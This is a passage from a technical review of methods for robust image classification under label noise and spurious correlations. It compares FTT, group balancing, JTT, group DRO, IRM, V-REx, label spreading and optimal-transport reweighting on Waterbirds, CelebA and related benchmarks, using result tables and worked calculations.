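Ye and colleagues tested FTT with the same label flips as in their ERM experiments. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, for different values of p and levels of core noise.

| Fraction frozen, p | 0% noise | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 95.0 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 91.4 |
| 0.25 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
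| 0.5 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| 0.75 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| 1 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

With clean labels, ERM is half a point ahead of FTT at its usual setting of p = 0.25. At 10% core noise, FTT leads by 4.8 points. (The gain of 4.5 points in the paper's abstract is over invariant risk minimisation, which did slightly better than ERM.)

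The last row helps explain the gain. At p = 1, PCA only rotates the pretrained features, so label errors can affect only the last layer. Accuracy stays at about 93% regardless of the noise level, and at 10% noise no mixture of frozen and trained features does better. At that noise level, FTT outperforms ERM because it preserves the features the network learned before training on Waterbirds.

The results at intermediate noise levels are closer to what the theorem describes. At 4% noise, p = 0.75 gives 93.7%, about one percentage point more than either ERM or the pretrained features alone. The frozen and trained features therefore seem to complement each other. But the differences are small, and the results are averages over ten runs, reported without a measure of spread.

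### Results on other datasets

On CelebA, FTT matched or beat ERM at every noise level, but never by more than 0.7 points. Pretrained features alone averaged 92.2%, two points below ERM, and were worse than ERM even at 10% noise. Training on labels is evidently more useful for hair colour than for birds. These figures also come from the test described earlier, where a classifier can do fairly well by using gender.

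The results were clearer on Dominoes. Averaged over the 25 combinations of core and spurious noise, worst-group accuracy was 78.1% with FTT and 74.0% with ERM. Both methods did well when the photographs' labels were more reliable than the digits'. When the digits' labels were more reliable, FTT outperformed ERM by about four points on average and by up to nine.

Ye and colleagues also tried three datasets with no added noise and no designated spurious feature. Each has images from four *domains*, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on three domains, retrained the last layer on the fourth and measured accuracy there.

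| Mean accuracy (%) | Classes | ERM | Group DRO | FTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 76.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 5 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 85.6 |

FTT had the highest accuracy on ten of the twelve test domains. Since nobody controlled the noise in these datasets, the results don't establish that noise was the reason. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that ERM tends to discard pretrained features that are useful in new domains.

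### Limits of the method

FTT can only preserve a core feature that the pretrained network already computes. Waterbirds is a favourable case in this respect. Ye and colleagues note that PCA doesn't work on a network with random weights, and suggest *contrastive learning* instead, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. If contrastive learning also misses the core feature, FTT may do no better than ERM.

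Evidence on the variance requirement is mixed. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested three networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first 40 principal directions contained at least 98.5% of the variation between class averages, as FTT would need. Ye and colleagues found that 64 principal directions of the finished FTT representation were enough for 93.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although that representation includes features trained on labels.

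In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, the whitened classifier did better on Waterbirds than the unwhitened one and relied on directions with much less variance. This suggests that a small p could discard useful core information while keeping the background. The finding may not carry over to frozen unsupervised features, though, because the underlying networks had also been trained on the labels.

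Like plain last-layer retraining, FTT needs labelled data in which the spurious correlation is weak or absent. If the training correlation remained, least squares with unlimited data would return the ERM mixture even though the frozen features are available.

### Ignoring label noise altogether

A related approach freezes the whole representation and fits only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted such classifiers, without correcting for wrong labels, on features from networks trained elsewhere or without labels. Their best features came from DINOv2, a large *self-supervised* network, meaning one trained on images alone.

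On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 99.3% accuracy with clean labels, 99.1% with half of the labels wrong and 95.5% with 80% wrong. Random errors reduced accuracy only slightly because they spread evenly over nine wrong classes, so the true class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. With errors that depended on the image, accuracy fell to 74.7% when half of the labels were wrong.

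Zhu and colleagues also used labels with real human errors. Their classifier beat the leading noise-correction methods on four of five label sets for CIFAR-10, and by 83.2% to 73.8% on the harder CIFAR-100. The strength of DINOv2 explains much of this advantage. The same procedure did worse on CIFAR-10 than all four methods they compared when it used features from a smaller network trained without labels on CIFAR-10 images only.

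Another of their experiments directly supports freezing. They fitted the linear classifier on a small version of DINOv2, then trained the whole network. This raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean CIFAR-10 labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst set of human labels, about 40% of which are wrong. CIFAR-10 has no designated spurious feature, so the drop probably came from memorising wrong labels rather than from competition between core and spurious features.

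The theory of Zhu and colleagues helps to separate these two problems. For two classes, let q(x) be the probability of class 1 given the image x according to the true labels, and q̃(x) the same probability according to the recorded labels. Their *relative signal strength* is

M(x) = max(0, (q̃(x) − ½) / (q(x) − ½))

It is zero where the best guess for the recorded label differs from the best guess for the true one. If M exceeds κ on all but a fraction ε of images, ERM on n noisy examples has an expected error above the best possible of at most roughly

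ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

where V measures the flexibility of the classifier. This omits constants and logarithms, and assumes that the classifier can represent the best rule for the recorded labels. In the worst case, no other method that learns from the noisy data alone can do much better.

If labels flip independently at rate η, M is 1 − 2η on every image, and the flips shrink least-squares weights by the same factor. With 10% flips, M is 0.8 everywhere, so ignoring the noise works well with enough data, even if the images contain a spurious background.

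Core noise is different when the background follows the recorded label. In the earlier example, the bird matches that label 90% of the time and the background matches it 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the best guess for the recorded label follows the background, so M is zero. They disagree in 14% of training images (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), and more data won't correct the mistakes on those images. If backgrounds are unrelated to birds at test time, the two disagree in half of the images. The theorem doesn't cover that shift, because it assumes the same distribution of images in training and at test time. Good performance without noise correction on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that a linear classifier will ignore a spurious feature.

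### Recent tests with frozen features

Wang and Zhang (2026) flipped CIFAR-10 labels and found that a linear classifier on frozen features can still memorise them, though they used only 5,000 training images. With 40% of labels wrong and a standard ridge penalty, accuracy on one network's 1,280 features fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. Keeping only the leading 60 or so principal directions raised it to 85.0%. Keeping all the features and using 1,000 clean validation examples to choose a stronger penalty worked slightly better. Zhu and colleagues also tuned their penalty, so their results don't show that freezing alone prevents memorisation.

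In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the labels correct and added a spurious feature by overlaying each CIFAR-10 image with one of ten textures. They varied how often the texture matched the class, fitted linear classifiers to frozen features, and tested them on images whose texture belonged to a different class.

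| Texture matches label in training | Accuracy on mismatched images | Predictions that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The classifiers relied more on the texture when there was less spurious noise, as in the linear model. The labels had no errors, so the classifiers probably used the texture to make up for objects that were hard to recognise from the features. The figures are averages over seven kinds of features, including raw pixels and networks pretrained on labels, so they don't measure how well self-supervised features perform on their own.

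Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, first on images whose texture matched the label only at chance level, then on images whose texture always matched it. Accuracy on mismatched images was 30.5% after the first stage and fell to 4.7% after a single pass through the second-stage data. Freezing the representation before the second stage would have preserved it, but a last layer fitted to the second-stage data could still have relied on texture.

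Remedies for label noise and spurious correlations can also conflict. Wang and Zhang got better results with noisy labels by limiting the use of low-variance directions, through PCA or a stronger penalty. Whitening makes those directions easier to use, which helped on Waterbirds when the labels had no added noise. If a dataset has many wrong labels and a high-variance background, a change that reduces memorisation may therefore increase reliance on the background.

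## Reweighting and invariance penalties when labels are wrong

Some methods address spurious correlations without a separate retraining dataset by reweighting the training examples or adding a penalty that discourages the network from relying on the background. Many of these methods emphasise examples where the label and background disagree, but a wrong label can also cause this disagreement.

### Balancing the groups

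*Group balancing* gives the same total weight to each combination of label and spurious feature. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Half the weight in each class falls on each background, so the background no longer correlates with the label. One can balance the groups by discarding examples from the larger groups, sampling the smaller groups more often, or multiplying the smaller groups' losses by a weight. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) compares these techniques for balancing classes and notes that sampling more often and weighting the losses are equivalent on average.

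Even when background and label are uncorrelated, least squares can give the background some weight if it helps to correct the prediction made from the bird. Whether it helps depends on where the noise enters. With core noise, the background follows the recorded label, so the background and the bird are independent given that label. Balancing then makes the background independent of both bird and label, and its weight is exactly zero. In the earlier example with 10% core noise and a 95% reliable background, ERM gave the bird a weight of 0.32 and the background 0.67. Balancing changes these to 0.8 and 0.

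Colored MNIST has this kind of noise, and methods that use group labels do well on it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM. The digit matches the recorded label only 75% of the time, so 73.1% is close to the best possible.

Independent label noise is different because the background follows the true label. Suppose the background matches the true label in 95% of images and 10% of labels then flip. The recorded label disagrees with the background in two cases:

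0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 (minority image, correct label)

0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 (majority image, wrong label)

Together these make up 14% of the images, and 68% of this apparent minority is mislabelled (0.095/0.14). In the apparent majority, the other 86%, only 0.6% are mislabelled (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of all images, divided by 0.86). Balancing multiplies the apparent minority's relative weight by 0.86/0.14 = 6.1, which raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 10% to 34%.

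If the bird always matches the true label and everything is coded as ±1, the balanced least-squares weights solve

w₁ + 0.67w₂ = 0.32

0.67w₁ + w₂ = 0

where w₁ is the weight on the bird and w₂ the weight on the background. The solution is w₁ = 0.58 and w₂ = −0.39.

| Flip rate | Apparent minority mislabelled | Apparent majority mislabelled | Bird weight after balancing | Background weight after balancing |
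|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.47 | −0.39 |
| 30% | 89% | 2.2% | 0.36 | −0.31 |

Without balancing, the background's weight would be zero in every row. Balancing therefore makes the classifier rely on the background, in the opposite direction from usual. With 10% of labels flipped, the score in favour of the true class is 0.96 when bird and background disagree and 0.19 when they agree. Both scores are positive, so the classifier makes no mistakes if it can identify the bird perfectly. If the bird is hard to identify, most errors will fall on ordinary images, where bird and background agree, such as ducks on water.

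With unlimited data, balancing by the true groups would avoid the problem. The weights would be 0.8 and 0 because the flips would be equally common in every group.

Balancing does even worse on the modified Waterbirds of Ye and colleagues at 10% core noise, because every mismatch is a labelling error. Balancing gives those errors half the total weight. The same calculation yields a weight of −0.51 on the bird and 0.49 on the background.

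### Methods that look for high losses

Group annotations are often unavailable, so several methods use the loss to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network with ERM, collects the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. CVaR-DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, which Ye and colleagues set to 20% for Waterbirds.

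A better first network can raise the share of wrong labels among the examples JTT selects. When 10% of labels are flipped independently, a first network that predicts from the background misclassifies the apparent minority, 68% of which is mislabelled, whereas one that predicts from the bird misclassifies only the flipped examples, so every example it selects has a wrong label. In both cases, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nine to one among images where bird and background agree. If each selected example counts more than nine times, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones and the second network learns to misclassify these images.

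Ye and colleagues tested both methods on Waterbirds and retrained the last layer afterwards, as they did for ERM.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 0% core noise | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | 94.3 | 92.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

The repeated 77.8% is the score a classifier would get by always answering "landbird", since landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images on each background. CVaR-DRO's average accuracy is also 77.8% at these three noise levels. Its representation had probably collapsed so far that a new last layer could no longer separate landbirds from waterbirds.

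Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results to emphasis on mislabelled examples, which fits the calculation above. But some of the gap may come from their settings for JTT and CVaR-DRO, which earlier work had chosen on the original data and which included a penalty on the weights a thousand times as strong as ERM's.

Results with independent flips in the training labels show the same weakness. Jo and colleagues quote published JTT results on Waterbirds in which worst-group accuracy falls from 84.6% with clean labels to 56.5% at a 10% flip rate and 6.0% at 20%. With two classes, 6.0% is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the wrong labels had outweighed the correct ones.

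Group DRO doesn't have to guess which examples are in the minority, but its groups usually depend on the recorded labels. It increases the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, and an apparent minority full of wrong labels has a high loss even for a good classifier. In the linear example with 10% label flips and squared loss, it gives the apparent minority 54% of the weight, slightly more than balancing does. The classifier's weights become 0.54 on the bird and −0.43 on the background. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9% with 10% label flips and to 52.2% with 30%.

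### When loss weights stop mattering

Even when every label is correct, weights on the loss have little effect on the final classifier if it can fit every training example.

Under squared loss, an interpolating classifier has zero loss on every example, so its weighted loss is also zero for any choice of weights. The weights change the size of each gradient step, but gradient descent started from zero still ends at the smallest-norm interpolating solution.

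Logistic loss never reaches zero, but once an example's margin m is large, its loss is approximately e^(−m). With a loss weight ω, this becomes

ωe^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω))

so the weight acts like a fixed reduction of ln ω in the margin. A weight of 19, which would balance a 95% correlation, amounts to a reduction of 2.9. This matters when margins are around 3, but it becomes negligible as they grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) is the source of the earlier result that, without loss weights, training approaches the largest-margin classifier. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) asks whether loss weights change this limit. According to a later summary by Stromberg and colleagues, they don't, though they can speed up convergence on unbalanced data.

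*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that linearly independent inputs are always separable, whatever their labels.

Because margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, the example weights lose their effect slowly. This explains a result in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), whose linear example has 1,200 noise features and a spurious feature with a range four times as wide as the core feature's. Discarding majority examples led the model to rely on the core feature. Reweighting also worked, but only with carefully timed early stopping.

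Discarding examples changes which ones the classifier has to fit, so its effect doesn't fade. But it doesn't always help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that the largest-margin classifier can use either the core feature alone or a mixture of core and spurious features, depending on the tails of each group's distribution. The tails matter because the most extreme examples determine the margin.

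Another option is to multiply the score inside the loss by a different factor for each group. At convergence, a group with half the factor gets twice the margin. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* analyses a loss of this kind and shows that adding a constant inside the loss isn't enough. An added constant is nearly the same as a loss weight, as the formula above shows.

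The earlier idealised case with perpendicular nuisance vectors allows an exact comparison. It had 990 majority examples, 10 minority examples and nuisance vectors of squared length 20. In the last two columns below, 10% of the labels in each group are flipped, and the groups are defined by the recorded labels.

| Method | Bird, clean labels | Background, clean labels | Bird, 10% flips | Background, 10% flips |
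|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, or any loss weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Minority margin 1.98 times as large | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.77 | −0.07 |

With clean labels, both discarding majority examples and using the larger margin remove the model's reliance on the background. With flipped labels, discarding does badly because 99 of the 108 examples in the apparent minority are mislabelled. The larger margin makes each wrong label harder to fit, but it overcorrects only slightly because it keeps all the correctly labelled majority examples.

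### Choosing loss weights for a small retraining set

Last-layer retraining usually falls between the two extremes of unlimited data and perfectly separable data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues show that loss weights still work there, as long as they exceed the ratio of class sizes by enough. For squared loss and two Gaussian classes, their formula for the weight that equalises the two error rates simplifies to

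(n_large − d/2) / (n_small − d/2)

where n_large and n_small are the class sizes and d is the number of features. It is as if fitting the features used up d/2 examples from each class. For classes of 80 and 20 examples and 20 features, this gives the earlier weight of 7 (70/10). With 30 features it is 65/5 = 13.

The weight becomes infinite when d reaches twice the size of the small class. Beyond that point, no finite weight equalises the error rates, and the small class always has the higher error.

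The formula can't be applied directly to a typical network, because a representation with hundreds of features would exceed the limit for most small retraining sets. Most of those features hardly vary, so Stromberg and colleagues count only the principal directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. This gave two directions for a CIFAR-10 task with airplanes and trucks, and three for a CelebA task of recognising straight hair, which 21% of the images have. For 20 CelebA retraining images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, compared with 3.8 from the class ratio, and the larger weight gave a much better worst-class accuracy. The formula was less accurate with 1,000 images, where neither it nor the class ratio gave the best weight.

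They study classes rather than groups, and their labels are correct. Wrong labels would affect unbalanced classes in the same way as unbalanced groups. If 20% of the examples belong to the small class and 10% of all labels flip, 31% of the examples recorded as the small class are wrong, compared with 3% of those recorded as the other class. Giving the small class a larger weight also gives those errors more influence.

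### Penalties for differences between environments

Invariance penalties instead require training data from several *environments*, such as the two Colored MNIST training sets, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. A rule based on colour works better in one environment than in the other, while a rule based on the digit works equally well in both.

V-REx adds λ times the variance of the environments' losses to their average. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour, with the log-odds of 1.73 from the pooled data, has a logistic loss of 0.34 in one environment and 0.51 in the other. Its average loss is 0.42, which is lower than the 0.56 of a classifier that uses only the digit. But the digit classifier has the same loss in both environments, so its penalty is zero, while the colour classifier's penalty is 0.0075λ. Above λ = 19, the digit classifier has the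 lower total.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all scores by a number w and measures how steeply each environment's loss changes with w at w = 1. The penalty is λ times the square of this slope, so it is zero when making the classifier more or less confident wouldn't lower the loss in any environment.

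Qiao and Low argue that these penalties also resist the memorisation of wrong labels. For IRMv1, they treat a single example as if it were a whole environment and compare its gradient with ERM's. If m is the example's margin and q the predicted probability of its recorded label, the penalty multiplies the ERM gradient by

1 − 2λm(1 − q)(1 − mq)

When this factor is negative, training moves the prediction away from the recorded label. With λ = 100, the factor becomes negative once q exceeds about 50.3%, and it is about −25 at q = 62%. Above 78% it is positive again, and training moves the prediction toward the recorded label. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by many examples can push a prediction through the negative range.

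The argument is weaker for an environment with many examples, because IRMv1 averages the slopes before squaring them. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong and a network memorises half of them in each environment, so its training accuracy is 87.5%. If its log-odds for the predicted label are always ln 7 = 1.95, its confidence matches its accuracy and the penalty is zero. The penalty can therefore slow memorisation but doesn't rule it out. Training on small batches may bring the method closer to the single-example calculation.

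For V-REx, the multiplier on the gradient of environment e, apart from a constant, is

1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)

where R_e is that environment's loss and R̄ is the average loss. With λ = 100 and losses of 0.40 and 0.44, the multipliers are −3 and 5. Training then raises the lower loss, which can undo memorisation in that environment. But if the network memorises at the same rate in both environments, the losses stay equal and V-REx offers no resistance.

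Group DRO has no such reversal. Memorising a wrong label always lowers the loss of the group that contains it, so switching between groups only slows memorisation.

### Colored MNIST and real images

Experiments on Colored MNIST support Qiao and Low's account. With few wrong labels, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As the noise increased, IRM and V-REx did increasingly better than ERM, with group DRO slightly behind them. Qiao and Low then trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, with 25% of labels flipped. ERM and group DRO memorised the flipped labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties mostly didn't.

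These results don't show that resistance to memorisation caused the gains. The flips may be core noise, as in the Colored MNIST experiment of Sanyal and colleagues. If so, colour becomes the better predictor once more than 15% of labels are flipped, and ERM would switch to it even with unlimited data. IRM and V-REx could do better simply because they detect that colour's reliability differs between the environments.

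The advantage disappeared on real images. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and defined environments in two ways. In the first, each of the four groups is an environment. The second, marked with a plus sign below, has two environments, one with twice as many minority images as the other.

| Worst-group accuracy with 10% flips (%) | Waterbirds+ | CelebA+ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
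|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 65.6 | 61.7 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| IRM | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| V-REx | 66.6 | 69.9 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

V-REx has the best results in the first two columns but does worse than ERM in the last two. IRM does worse than ERM in all four. On four datasets of images from different domains, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM, and the best method was Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples.

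One explanation Qiao and Low offer is that the environments are too similar. They report that the correlation differs between environments by less than two percentage points in the two datasets marked with a plus sign, although the image counts for Waterbirds give a difference of about three. For a background rule with a given confidence, the V-REx penalty is proportional to the square of this difference, so a two-point difference gives one twenty-fifth of the penalty of the ten-point difference on Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low also observed less memorisation on Waterbirds, probably because pretrained networks need fewer training steps. Their search over settings was limited, and their group DRO results with clean labels were well below published ones.

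The ERM row also shows how limited data can make balancing harmful. When each group is an environment, ERM gives all four groups equal weight. These are the true groups, because the environments were fixed before the labels were flipped. With clean labels, this gave 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.5% on the version with two environments. With 10% of labels flipped, it gave 61.4%, compared with 64.6%. There are only 56 waterbirds on land, and balancing makes each count about 21 times as much, so the five or six with wrong labels have a large influence. Balancing by true groups does no harm in the linear calculation, which assumes unlimited data.

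### Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours

If wrong labels are what misleads reweighting, one remedy is to correct them first. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, do this just before last-layer retraining:

1. Compute the representation of every retraining example.
2. Find each example's k nearest neighbours in that representation.
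3. Replace its label with the majority label among those neighbours.
4. Pass the corrected labels to an existing retraining method.

If all the neighbours belong to the same true class and 10% of labels are wrong, a vote among 11 neighbours is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. At 30% wrong labels, it is wrong about 8% of the time, but with 51 neighbours this falls to about 0.1%. Noisier labels therefore require more neighbours, and Stromberg and colleagues found the same in their experiments. Using too many neighbours can make the vote less accurate if a class consists of several small clusters, as in Colored MNIST.

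They combine the vote with two methods that, like JTT, emphasise misclassified examples but retrain only the last layer. RAD finds these examples with a heavily penalised linear classifier and gives them more weight. SELF retrains only on those with the highest losses. With 10% flips on Waterbirds, SELF's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6%, but with label spreading it was 89.6%. RAD's accuracy fell more slowly and also recovered with label spreading.

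The method needs no group annotations for training, but it does need a clean set with group annotations for choosing its settings. Stromberg and colleagues also assume that the network producing the representation was trained on clean labels. When Jo and colleagues dropped this assumption and repeated the test with noisy labels throughout training, the benefit was much smaller.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
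|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, network trained on clean labels | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Label spreading and RAD, network trained on clean labels | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| Label spreading and RAD, noisy labels throughout | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Optimal-transport reweighting, noisy labels throughout | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Ordinary group balancing also held up well in Stromberg and colleagues' experiments, scoring 90.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 84.8% with 30% flipped, though it required correct background annotations. This is consistent with the earlier calculation because they retrained on Waterbirds validation images, where the backgrounds are evenly split, so flips contaminate matched and mismatched images equally.

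### Reweighting by optimal transport

The method in the last row of the table, by Jo and colleagues, gives mislabelled examples less weight instead of correcting their labels. It compares the training images with a small *reference set* of validation images that have correct class labels and group annotations. For Waterbirds, the standard reference set is the 599 validation images with mismatched backgrounds.

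*Optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, where the cost here is the squared distance between image features. Jo and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. Compute features for all images with a pretrained network that has never seen the training labels.
2. For each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images recorded as that class onto the reference images of that class.
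3. Give each training image a number f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight.
4. Sample images in proportion to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and train one network with ERM. The method also gives both classes equal total weight and caps the largest weights.

The reference images for "waterbird" are waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on water differ from them in background, and landbirds on land mislabelled "waterbird" differ in the bird itself, so both are far from the reference images and get little weight. Correctly labelled waterbirds on land get a lot of weight, whereas a method based on loss would treat them the same as the mislabelled landbirds. With the original labels, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 1.9 for waterbirds on water, where 1 is the weight in ordinary training.

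Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7% when Jo and colleagues weighted each image only by its distance from the nearest reference images. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and weighting by distance alone gives all of these training images a high weight. In optimal transport, each reference image can receive only a fixed amount of weight, which is divided among the training images near it.

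Reweighting and invariance penalties differ most when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

| Share of minority labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label spreading and RAD (%) | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Optimal-transport reweighting (%) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |

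Flipping 60% of the minority labels changes only 144 of the 4,795 training labels, or 3%. This harms label spreading far more than flipping 30% of all labels, because a vote among an example's neighbours fails when most of them are also mislabelled. Even with 40% wrong labels, a vote among 11 neighbours from the same group is wrong about a quarter of the time, and neighbours that share only the background make errors more common. On CelebA, where only blond men had flipped labels, raising the flip rate from 10% to 60% reduced label spreading from 79.4% to 63.7% and optimal-transport reweighting from 90.6% to 84.8%.

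Optimal-transport reweighting achieves this using only a few clean reference labels. With about 60 reference images instead of 599, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 89.8%. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered it to 82.5%. Using the whole validation set without group annotations gave 89.3%, but Waterbirds is favourable for this test because its validation backgrounds are evenly split.

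Choosing the reference set also requires some knowledge of the noise. Jo and colleagues used equal numbers of matched and mismatched reference images in each class when label flips were spread evenly over all groups, but only mismatched images when the flips were in the minority. On CivilComments, where the main imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments, the method had little advantage. At 30% flips, it reached 63.1%, about the same as label spreading and a simpler method that reweights by loss.

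Their tests with added label noise also omit the obvious comparison of fitting a new last layer, on pretrained features, to 599 correctly labelled images on mismatched backgrounds and a similar number on matched ones. Ye and colleagues got about 93% on Waterbirds from a similar procedure at 10% core noise, compared with 89.4% for optimal-transport reweighting at 10% flips, though they defined the groups differently.
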